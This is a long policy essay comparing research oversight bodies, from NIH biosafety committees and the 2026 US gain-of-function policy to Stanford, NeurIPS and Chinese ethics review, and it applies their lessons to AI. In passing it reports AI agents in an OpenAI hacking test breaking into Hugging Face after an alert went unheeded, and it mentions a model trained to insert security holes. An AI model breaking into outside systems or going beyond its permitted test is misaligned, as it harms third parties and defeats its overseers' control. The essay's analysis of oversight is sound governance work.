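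The committee met in public and advised NIH's director, who made the decisions. Its guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money for this research, while companies could follow them voluntarily. As experiments went ahead without the feared epidemics, NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most of this work no longer needed national review. The committee moved on to reviewing gene therapy trials. In 2013 a panel of the Institute of Medicine advised limiting these reviews to exceptional trials, because other regulators already covered the rest, and NIH ended the review of individual trials in 2019.

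This is a rare example of a review body that gave up work once it was no longer needed. As in Cambridge, though, the lack of epidemics doesn't show that review kept anyone safe.

### Local biosafety committees

The same guidelines created institutional biosafety committees, which still do most of the review. Each has at least five members, who together must know enough to judge the safety of the work. At least two must have no tie to the institution apart from serving on the committee, and they represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. The Common Rule requires only one unaffiliated member on an IRB, and that person doesn't have to represent the community.

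A committee must approve the riskier experiments before they start and decide what containment they need. American laboratories work at four biosafety levels, each with stricter practices and equipment than the one below. Under the current rules, which NIH (2026) compares with rules it has proposed, an institution must register its committee with NIH. It must also report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures to dangerous germs immediately. It needs NIH's permission to lower a project's containment level. The full committee must review even low-risk work because it isn't allowed to delegate.

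It is hard to say how well these committees work. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, asked institutions across the country for their committees' minutes and concluded that many committees seldom met or barely existed. That evidence is old, and an institution that failed to send minutes may still have held meetings. Better evidence would compare accidents at institutions with stronger and weaker committees. But the Congressional Research Service found that no single repository collects reports of laboratory incidents, and that some incidents are never reported outside the institution where they happened.

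NIH has been making the committees less private. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, NIH began posting the committees' membership in June 2025 and now expects institutions to publish the minutes of committee meetings. The draft rules would also require institutions to post every incident report online. Currently, anyone who wants to read the reports sent to NIH has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

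NIH's current guidelines apply to genetically engineered material, so they don't require a committee to review work with an unmodified virus, however deadly. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to natural germs that cause human disease, and to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. In exchange, one committee member or a small group could approve several classes of low-risk work. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and NIH hasn't yet issued a final version.

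### Advice after the virus existed

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, founded in 2004, advises the government on research that others could misuse. It has up to 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, public health, law and national security. It doesn't normally review individual projects.

The board made an exception in 2011, when the government asked it about two unpublished papers. Two teams using NIH funds had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. The board first recommended that the journals leave out important details. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it voted unanimously to support publishing one paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other. Both appeared in full that year.

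The board had the right expertise, but the altered viruses already existed, so it could only advise on how much to tell other people. A review body would have needed to see the plans years earlier to consider whether the viruses were worth making.

### The federal review of 2017

In October 2014, after the H5N1 dispute and several unrelated accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions, according to a Congressional Research Service brief (2025).

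At NIH, a committee of the agency's own scientists decided which projects the pause covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how members raised concerns among themselves about a 2016 proposal for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but relied on assumptions and let it through. Its publisher, U.S. Right to Know, campaigns against this kind of research. The emails are better evidence that the vetting was informal than that the decision was wrong, and experts still disagree about whether the pause should have covered the project.

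A permanent review replaced the pause in December 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, set up a group of federal officials to examine proposals that might create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The group advised the agency that wanted to fund the work. HHS didn't publish the members' names, and only a handful of projects reached the group. The White House had asked other agencies to set up similar reviews, but the Congressional Research Service found that only HHS did.

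The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) judged the review process itself "generally appropriate" and worried mainly about how research was identified for review. It found that the policy could overlook some research that might produce a pandemic pathogen, and that it gave investigators and their institutions too small a role in identifying such research. The review was meant for pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, but Covid had shown that a virus can cause a catastrophe while killing only a small fraction of the people it infects.

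A Senate subcommittee also examined whether HHS applied its definition consistently (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 117-555*). Wolinetz (2024), who had led NIH's science policy office, defended the system, telling senators that American oversight of pathogen research was arguably the most rigorous in the world. That may well have been true, but even the world's strictest oversight can let agencies decide which of their own projects get reviewed.

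Reform was slow. The advisory board began discussing changes in January 2020, then paused the discussions so its members could work on the pandemic (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public wouldn't get detailed information about the risky projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the policy and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

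### The July 2026 policy, step by step

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and requires a national review of work that might become such research.

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants NIH money to test a new flu drug. Her team will grow a flu virus in the presence of the drug for several weeks, and the virus could evolve resistance even though nobody wants it to.

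Before applying for funding, a researcher must decide whether her project meets, or might meet, the definition of dangerous research, and attest to her answer in writing. Her university must attest that someone has evaluated the proposal and that her answer is correct. If she answers no (a "negative attestation"), her application goes through the normal process, though the funding agency must check her answer before it pays.

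If she answers that it might, she goes to her university's institutional review entity, a new kind of committee with at least five members who know enough life science to review such work. The policy encourages universities to add local residents and members of the biosafety committee but doesn't require either. Members can't have a conflict of interest in the research they review. They and the virologist write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. If NIH is interested in funding the project, they write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan might call for using a weakened strain of the virus and destroying any sample that shows resistance.

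NIH then sends these documents to the independent third-party review body, which will serve every federal agency. The body should make a recommendation within 90 calendar days where practicable, or within 30 in an emergency or an urgent national security case. NIH makes the final decision. If it funds the project, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan.

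If the danger grows during the experiment, the virologist must stop the work and tell her university and NIH. If the work may have become a kind that is banned, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The national body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. This addresses the weak point of the 2017 review, because a researcher who answers no knows that someone outside the funding agency might check. But there is no minimum, so the body could lawfully audit none.

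A researcher who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life science funding for up to five years, and the government may attribute the violation to the university. The same penalties can apply to someone who fails to recognize that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous. This gives researchers good reason to report early, but also to say that an experiment "might" be dangerous whenever they are unsure, which could overload the national body with harmless proposals.

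### Who sits on the national body, and does it exist?

The policy calls for officials and experts in many fields, including molecular biology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics, but reserves no seat for a member of the public. The body has to provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. That would be a clear improvement on the anonymous HHS group.

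The agencies had 90 days, until October 18, to create the body. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, gives the deadline as October 26, apparently counting from the policy's release. By early December the government did not appear to have announced the body or named its members. It could have set the body up quietly, but Harvard Medical School, in a list with entries up to November 16, still tells researchers to watch for guidance from the agencies. The policy gives two different deadlines for that guidance, mid-November and mid-January 2027.

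NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspected gain-of-function projects paused until both the guidance and the review body are in place. According to the *Science* report, 40 such projects have been stopped since 2025.

Someone outside the funding agency will now examine the riskiest proposals, but the agencies jointly create the reviewing body, some of its members will be government officials, and the agency that wants to fund a project still makes the final decision. The argument by Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, that funders will no longer be able to grade their own work is therefore only partly true. The *Risky Research Review Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2024, would go further by creating an independent agency, with nine members appointed by the president, to review federal funding for life sciences research. A Senate committee sent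 a newer version of the bill to the full Senate in September 2025.

| Body | Members | Power over a single study |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, from 1978 | 25, about a third from outside laboratory science | Advised NIH's director |
| Institutional biosafety committee | At least five, two with no other tie to the institution | Can refuse approval |
| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | Up to 25 experts | Advises if the government asks |
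| HHS review group, from 2017 | Federal officials | Advised the funding agency |
| Institutional review entity, 2026 | At least five life science experts | Assesses risk with the researcher, then checks the plan |
| National review body, 2026 | Officials and experts | Makes a recommendation to the funding agency |

The local biosafety committee is the only one of these bodies that can refuse a study by itself, and the only current one that must include people who represent the surrounding community. But it has a conflict of interest, because it is part of the institution that wants to do the research. The conflict is worse for the new institutional review entity, because its members help the researcher write the risk assessment and later judge whether the plan still works, and all five could be the researcher's colleagues.

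### Seven outcomes instead of a list of germs

Research falls under the ban if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes in a biological agent:

- making it more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
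- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or large losses to farming.

A 2012 federal policy used almost the same seven outcomes, but applied them only to 15 listed agents and toxins. A list is easy to follow because researchers know which agents they work with, but it can't include a virus that nobody has discovered. In 2019, the list would have missed the virus that causes Covid. The new policy drops the list, so it can cover any microbe. It also explicitly covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Some scientists fear these organisms could threaten all life on Earth.

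The drawback is uncertainty about which experiments the policy covers. The policy defines "potential" as an outcome that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It gives no numbers for either phrase. Even members of a single IRB can disagree about what "likely" means, so committees at hundreds of universities will probably disagree about "non-trivial".

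### Why computer work is mostly left out

The federal funding policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when its purpose is to design a new biological agent such as a more contagious virus, unless the research involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

The government doesn't explain in the policy why it chose not to restrict risky computational work. An obvious argument is that a file can't infect anyone, and a ban could cover a lot of ordinary vaccine research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the administration is also promoting AI in biology through its Genesis Mission. The White House instead plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

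The exemption fits awkwardly with the rest of the policy, which counts information hazards among the consequences that can make research dangerous. If a design leaks, someone else could build it without applying for a federal grant. Screening of DNA orders might catch that person later, since buyers of synthetic DNA usually order it from suppliers. According to Harvard Medical School's list, federally funded researchers will have to use suppliers that follow a new screening policy by July 2027. The month before the gain-of-function policy came out, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening of online DNA orders mandatory. Screening is a sensible second barrier, but it would do little to stop someone who can make the DNA without a supplier.

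### Objections and replies

Scientists who want tighter controls and scientists who don't have both complained about the policy's wording. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes Lipsitch, who thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is intended to discourage research on infectious diseases in general. She also argues that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, since they run it to find out.

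Others object to the ban itself. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says he would rather the country invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease.

Officials answer that some research is too dangerous to do at all, and that the policy doesn't stop anyone from developing essential medical products. A footnote allows reviewers to weigh a project's value for new treatments against its dangers. Researchers aren't expected to foresee everything under the policy, but they are expected to stop when something goes wrong. This partly answers Gronvall's point about prediction, though it would reassure more people if the penalties didn't also apply to researchers who, in good faith, fail to notice a problem.

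The projects already on hold support the critics. About half of the 40 involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, so few experts would expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Others study antibodies and don't use a live pathogen directly. Officials flagged these projects under the 2025 order, before the final policy existed. The national body may clear many of them, but researchers can't find out until it meets.

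### What carries over to AI

AI research closely resembles dangerous biology in two ways. An accident can spread beyond the building, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The research is also dual use, meaning that the same result can help both defenders and attackers. A company can use a hacking test to find weaknesses to fix, but others could use a full account of how the model broke in to carry out similar attacks.

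The duty to halt would also work well for AI, because AI researchers are no better than virologists at predicting how an experiment will turn out. Under a rule like the one for virologists, OpenAI would have had to stop its test after the June 27 alert until someone had reviewed it. Defining the scope by outcomes would also suit AI better than listing models by name, since any list would be out of date within months. An AI version might cover any experiment with a substantial risk that a model will break into outside computers or copy itself to them.

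The funding rules would work poorly for AI because the policy gets most of its force from federal money. A university that takes federal money must report even its privately funded gain-of-function work. The government only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funds to follow similar procedures, and warns that refusing may hurt their chances of future grants and contracts. This is already a large gap in biology, where consultants estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens took place in the private sector. The private share is far larger in frontier AI. Some AI companies sell to the government, so contract terms might influence them more than grants would, but a company could give up the contracts. The White House acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would take new legislation.

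Biology also has physical laboratories that the government can inspect. Federal law requires any laboratory that keeps certain dangerous pathogens, such as anthrax, to register with the government, whoever funds it. AI companies need no comparable license to run a hacking test. The largest training runs need huge data centers, which would be fairly easy to register. But once a model exists, a team can test it on rented computers, and someone who steals a copy can store it without laboratory equipment.

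The number of experiments may be the hardest difference between biology and AI to handle. The 2014 pause affected 18 projects and the 2025 pause at least 40, while Anthropic's first search for incidents covered 141,006 evaluation runs. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a biology project can contain many experiments, but no committee could read a plan for each run. A company also couldn't wait 90 days for every answer, since only 24 days passed between OpenAI's June alert and its public disclosure. A board for AI would have to approve whole classes of experiments in advance, much as NIH now proposes to let one committee member clear low-risk biology, and hold full meetings only for the few that are new or unusually dangerous.

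## What has been learned where AI research is already reviewed?

Reviewers of AI research seem to change some projects when they see the plan before the project is funded. When reviewers see only the finished paper, researchers mostly change the paper rather than the research. China has gone furthest by making review compulsory, even inside companies, but there is hardly any public evidence of what its committees decide.

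The evidence comes from a review that Stanford University attaches to some of its grants, ethics review at the large AI conference NeurIPS, and the committees that China has required since December 2023. None of these schemes was designed for hazardous experiments inside frontier AI companies, although China's rules could cover some of those experiments.

### Stanford's review before the grant

A group of Stanford scholars started the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to examine risks to society, which IRBs mostly leave out because the Common Rule excludes the long-range effects of new knowledge from their review. The Ethics and Society Review has force because researchers who win grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) can't receive the money until the review is complete.

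Stanford University's Ethics & Society Review asks funding applicants to submit a short statement with their proposal, describing whom the project might harm and what they will do about it. According to the scheme's website, the funder first judges proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund. A panel then sends comments to the researchers, suggests further risks or safeguards, and asks for written replies, which can include commitments. This takes one to two weeks. The panel then makes a recommendation, and the funder releases the money.

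One team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While preparing the statement, the researchers realized that somebody could use the tool to find poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to do more, because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users. The team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. Stanford HAI (2024) described the case in a letter to the National Science Foundation and said that it prompted the panel to develop a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. An IRB would probably never have seen this project, because it used data on chemicals and involved no human subjects.

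The 2021–22 panel had two staff members and seven faculty members, from communication, sociology, computer science, philosophy, history, biomedical ethics, and management science and engineering. All of them worked at Stanford, so they were reviewing their colleagues' work, and none was a layperson. This mix is good for considering whom a technology might harm once people use it, but weaker for reviewing a hacking test, because the list has no obvious specialist in network security.

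In 2021, Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who co-chairs the scheme, and his colleagues published a study of its first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked 16 of the teams for further rounds of discussion. Every researcher surveyed was willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research. Among the teams asked for more discussion, the figure was 67%, according to The Stanford Daily, the university's student newspaper.

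These results are encouraging, but the survey was very small. The margin of error on the 58% runs from 37% to 77%, which suggests about 26 people answered. Many respondents probably hoped for more grants from the same institute, and "influenced the design" could mean anything from dropping a dataset to consulting one more patient group. The founders were also evaluating their own scheme. A comparison with similar unreviewed projects would have been much more convincing.

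The Stanford Daily reports that some people asked the panel for a review when they didn't need one, which is a better sign. It also reports that the panel's staff began expanding the scheme into other areas of engineering.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%, privacy in 45%, and errors or malfunctions in the finished tool in 34%. Nearly all of these harms happen after somebody uses the research. Stanford HAI's list of the seven most common risks doesn't include accidents during an experiment, such as a model getting out of a test network. Stanford's researchers may rarely run such experiments, in which case the panel has had little practice reviewing them.

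The panel can't veto a project by itself. If it thinks no feasible safeguard is enough, it explains this to the researchers and tells the funder. The letter gives no count of how often that has happened.

HAI still required the review in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria. The Stanford Daily had earlier reported that the panel wasn't meant to decide whether a proposal should be funded. If HAI now uses the recommendations to choose between applicants, the panel has gained influence, but researchers may be less candid with it, because one who describes a serious risk might lose the grant to one who didn't notice any.

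Follow-up looks like the scheme's weak point. Winners must file a final report on their findings, impact, future plans and publications within 30 days of the project's end, but the call for proposals doesn't require them to say whether they did what they promised the panel. IRBs, by contrast, keep checking many studies while they run.

### NeurIPS reviews the finished paper

At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers usually get involved after the researchers have collected the data, trained the models and run the experiments. If a paper worries the technical reviewers or the area chairs who oversee them, they can flag it, and ethics reviewers then join the discussion. In its retrospective on 2021, NeurIPS compared this to asking an outside expert about a technical issue. The ethics reviewers give advice, and others decide whether to accept the paper.

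Rejection on ethical grounds seems to be rare. In 2021 the conference rejected one paper for ethical reasons and conditionally accepted several others (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*).

Reviewers raise concerns about far more papers than that. NeurIPS counted 474 flagged papers in 2022 and 502 in 2023, or about 4% of submissions each year. It doesn't seem to have published counts for 2024, 2025 or 2026.

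NeurIPS recruits its ethics reviewers through an open call. In 2026 it invited anyone "able and willing" to sign up online and to share the call with colleagues. Each volunteer would review up to five papers, either between July 6 and July 20 or during an emergency period that lasted until August 13. The 2024 call was much the same, and that year's two chairs were a Harvard professor and the director of AI at a New York City government office.

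Conferences may struggle to find enough volunteers for ethics review. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions, up from 9,467 in 2020. If reviewers flagged papers at the 2023 rate, about 800 would need ethics review. The conference would need more than 160 volunteers, each reading five papers, to read every flagged paper once.

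Technical reviewers also disagree about which papers to flag for ethics review. In 2021 NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same set of papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. The remaining 39 would have avoided ethics review if they had gone only to the other committee. NeurIPS published a Code of Ethics in 2023 and updated its reviewer guidelines to match. That may have made flagging more consistent, but the conference doesn't seem to have published a repeat of the experiment.

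The best evidence of what authors do after a flag comes from another conference, ICLR, which publishes every submission and its reviews, even when it rejects the paper. Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged papers there between 2022 and 2026. Among those that authors had withdrawn or ICLR had rejected, they identified 446 that later appeared in a new version. They compared each paper's two versions on the point that had worried the reviewer.

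| What changed after the flag | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Mainly methods, such as the data or the model | 5 |

Authors changed the research in only 76 cases, or 17%. Some removed details that could identify people, added safety tests or obtained IRB approval. The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author they interviewed said that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers."

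The 17% could understate the effect of flags, because the study misses authors who abandoned a project after receiving one. It could also overstate the effect, because an author might have changed the methods for another reason. Some flags were probably mistaken. In most of the 25 histories, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and leaving the research unchanged may sometimes have been right.

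Late review leaves authors with poor choices. They can add a paragraph on limitations in an afternoon, but collecting new data could take months. Nishi and colleagues therefore want conferences to review plans earlier and require authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

Late review is an even bigger problem for hazardous work. A conference can reject a paper about a model trained to insert security holes, but by then the model exists, and its creators can post the paper elsewhere. Similarly, the altered H5N1 viruses had already been made when a biosecurity board considered them in 2011.

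### China's compulsory committees

China's government requires companies as well as universities to seek review. Ten government bodies and state academies issued trial measures that took effect on December 1, 2023. An organization working in fields such as AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on sensitive ethical areas. The measures have a much wider remit than an IRB, covering research on people and animals as well as work that involves neither but might endanger health, the environment or public order.

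CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), a translation from a research center at Georgetown University, gives the main rules:

- The committee has at least seven members, who serve terms of up to five years.
- They include specialists in the relevant science, people with backgrounds in fields such as ethics and law, members of different genders, and members from other organizations.
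- At least five members attend a meeting, and they must come from the different categories.
- Two-thirds of those present must support a decision.
- The committee normally decides within 30 days, though it may extend the deadline.
- It reviews approved projects at least once a year in most cases, and can suspend or end them.

If five members of a Chinese committee attend, four must agree to approve a study. An American IRB with five members could approve one with two votes if only three members attended. The Chinese threshold applies to every decision, so refusing a study also takes four votes out of five. The Chinese measures don't specify how many members must come from outside, and they don't require a layperson. A company could therefore fill most of the committee with its own employees, although it must take steps to let them work independently.

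Some projects need a second review by outside experts. The 2023 list names seven kinds of research, including human stem cells in animal embryos and brain implants. Three kinds concern AI or computing:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilize public opinion or guide social awareness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

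Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to develop an AI system that adjusts patients' insulin without asking a doctor. The project's leader gives the company's committee a plan, a risk assessment and an emergency response plan. If the committee approves, the company applies to the provincial authorities, who convene at least five experts in the technology, along with specialists in areas such as ethics and law. Nobody from the company's committee may take part. Two-thirds of all the experts must agree on an opinion, and the authorities normally reply within 30 days. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on that opinion. The two stages could take about two months, and the committee would have to check the project at least every six months afterward.

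The committee should normally finish an emergency review within 72 hours, including the outside experts' review. At least one specialist in the subject has to take part, if only as a consultant. This procedure is for urgent research, such as a study during a public emergency, and not for deciding whether to halt a dangerous project. The project leader must "promptly" report a change in risk, but the measures set no deadline for the committee to respond.

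### China's separate rules for AI

China's government drafted separate measures for AI in 2025 and issued the final trial version on April 3, 2026. They took effect the same day and supplement the 2023 measures. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. This requirement partly addresses the same kind of shortage of AI knowledge that the Tanzanian committees had.

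The committee has to consider whether a system can cope with extreme situations, whether users can intervene, whether logs record what happened, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies. Somebody should have asked similar questions about OpenAI's hacking test. The committee also has to consider fairness, privacy, transparency and the project's value to society.

An organization without an adequate committee can have a new kind of service center do the review. This is a sensible way to help small companies, which might struggle to find seven qualified people. The same center can't do both the first and second reviews of a project. The measures don't specify who pays the centers, and a center that depended on fees from the companies it reviewed would have a reason to be lenient.

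Applicants have three working days to appeal a decision. If the appeal has enough merit, the same committee or center then has seven working days to decide again. In an emergency, the first stage of a two-stage review should take no more than 36 hours.

The new list for second review has only three items, which are nearly the same as the AI items from 2023. It names influence over public opinion, but not hacking tests, models that might copy themselves or AI systems that do AI research. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the 2025 draft, describes one aim as ensuring that technology doesn't undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". Some of what the Chinese government calls ethical risk is therefore political, and a strict review of a chatbot's effect on public opinion needn't make anyone safer.

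AI projects can also skip the second review if they already need registration or approval under other rules, such as those on generative AI services, and if that process includes ethical requirements. The exemption spares companies from proving the same thing twice. But it might also mean that the officials who register a product replace the independent experts who would have reviewed the research.

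### How the committees behave in practice

There is little public evidence of what Chinese committees do with AI projects. Organizations must register their committees on a national platform and submit an annual report by March 31, so the government should know a good deal about their work. But it doesn't seem to have published how many AI projects the committees have refused, changed or stopped.

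Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, says that an active ethics committee has become a vital criterion when companies register their algorithms. That gives companies a strong reason to have a committee, but it is weaker evidence that the committee asks hard questions, because a company can satisfy a regulator with minutes of meetings at which everyone agreed.

The system was also still being set up in 2026. In May the industry ministry announced a pilot program in provinces that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists its tasks, which include guiding organizations in setting up committees and exploring how to build the service centers. If organizations still needed this guidance more than two years after the duty took effect, some had probably been slow to comply. But the ministry may mainly have wanted to adapt existing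 committees to the new AI rules.

China has penalties for starting work without approval, going beyond what a committee approved, or obtaining approval by fraud. These penalties depend on other laws, and the measures themselves set no fines. The public record contains no clear case of China punishing a company for running a hazardous AI experiment without review.

### What the schemes would do with a company's experiments

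The table shows how the rules apply to the four kinds of AI experiment that might need review. The answers for China assume the work takes place there.

| Experiment | Stanford | NeurIPS | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company tests a model's hacking with safeguards off | No | Only if it submits a paper and someone flags it | Probably its own committee, with a second review uncertain |
| A university team trains a model to insert security holes | Yes, if the grant program pays for it | Same, and after the model exists | Probably the university's committee |
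| A company leaves AI agents to improve its training methods | No | Same | Its own committee, if the company recognizes an ethical risk |
| Researchers test an insomnia chatbot on people | Yes, if the grant program pays for it | Same | Yes, and possibly outside experts |

The reviews at Stanford and NeurIPS both rely on researchers wanting something from the reviewer, a grant at Stanford and publication at NeurIPS. A frontier AI company testing an unreleased prototype needs neither, because the largest grant in Stanford's 2026 round would make no difference to it and it can keep its results secret.

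NeurIPS volunteers began their main round of ethics reviews on July 6, 2026, the day before OpenAI restarted the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The volunteers were reading finished papers, and the conference organizers had no way of knowing about the tests.

If a company later submits a paper claiming that its model is safe, reviewers often can't check the claim. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) that companies routinely withhold the test questions, scoring rules and procedures that an outsider would need. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment. Outside bodies also evaluated the model, but Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since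 a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers. They propose giving reviewers confidential access, which would help reviewers check the results but wouldn't let them stop the experiment.

Companies can also voluntarily set up reviews that go beyond what the Common Rule requires. Stanford University notes that Microsoft's research division has an ethics review program whose scope includes risks to society. Managers who create such a program can usually limit it.

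Of the three, only China's rules could apply to a company's internal experiments without a grant application or a paper to trigger the review. They cover research and development and require approval before the work starts. If OpenAI had been subject to them, its committee could have asked about monitoring before the hacking test and suspended the test after the June 27 alert. But the project's leader would have had to recognize the change in risk and report it. OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test after the alert, so the committee might never have heard about the alert.

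It is less clear whether an outside panel would have seen the plan. A hacking agent is highly autonomous, and the Chinese word for "safety" can also mean "security", so officials could treat such a test as falling under the third item on the list. A company could reply that it was measuring a model, not developing a decision-making system. The ministries could settle this by adding dangerous-capability evaluations to the list, which the measures allow them to adjust as needed.

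## How much delay does review cause, and what does it buy?

Approval for a medical study usually takes between two weeks and several months, though some approvals have taken more than two years. Nobody has measured how much harm these reviews prevent. AI companies would find such delays harder to accept than hospitals do, because the companies' models change within months and their AI agents already produce more work than any committee could read.

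### How long approval takes

Between 2002 and 2004, researchers sought approval for one observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and kept notes on their dealings with the clinics' review boards. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports that approval took a median of 286 days, with a range of 52 to 798, and about 4,680 hours of staff time. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only 10 sites used that route. Another 31 required full review, one exempted the study, and one rejected it as too risky. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly over the wording of the consent form. Only 12% asked for any change to procedures or substance.

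The boards' deliberations took up only part of those 286 days. The boards required a local investigator at each site, for instance, and about a fifth of the sites had to replace theirs during that time.

*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) found much quicker boards at 14 sites taking part in a project to improve care. Approval took 14 days on average, but the local researchers had taken 45 days to submit their applications, perhaps because they were unsure how the rules applied. An instant decision would have saved them only two weeks out of about two months. Similarly, *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in New South Wales, Australia, spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, including 32 days when the researchers themselves had them.

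The same study can also wait much longer at one board than at another. In 2005 researchers sent a proposal to study students' quality of life to the review boards of six medical schools. Committee review took from 6 to 115 days, according to an abstract listed by Stanford Health Care.

Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, gathered 52 studies of the demands that review places on researchers. They counted a demand as a burden only if it did not add to participants' protection. They concluded that the burden is real but that the evidence is too thin to estimate its size. The one exception was research at several sites, where they thought repeated local reviews were probably burdensome.

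Boards also cost money to run. Bioethics Today's *Jeremy Sugarman* summarizes a study from the mid-2000s in which the median cost at major medical centers was $741,920. Each review cost about $400 at centers with many studies and $600 at those with few. A review costs little compared with a clinical trial, so the time it takes matters more than the money.

Good recent figures are scarce. IFP, a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their own board, compared the speed of institutional and commercial boards using data from 2009 to 2011 from a single Veterans Affairs medical center.

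### Does the delay cost lives?

In 2011 Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a way to count the people who die because ethics rules hold up research. Their example is ISIS-2, a trial in the 1980s that tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on about 17,000 heart attack patients in 16 countries. British doctors only had to mention that the treatment was part of a study before enrolling a patient, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain enrolled about 6,000 patients and the United States only 400. Whitney and Schneider estimated that the trial would have finished eight months sooner if American hospitals had recruited at the British rate.

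The treatments cut the share of patients who died by 5.6 percentage points. About 19,633 Americans a month were eligible for them, and use of the drugs rose by about 75 percentage points after the results came out. The calculation is:

19,633 patients a month × 0.056 × 8 months × 0.75 ≈ 6,600 deaths

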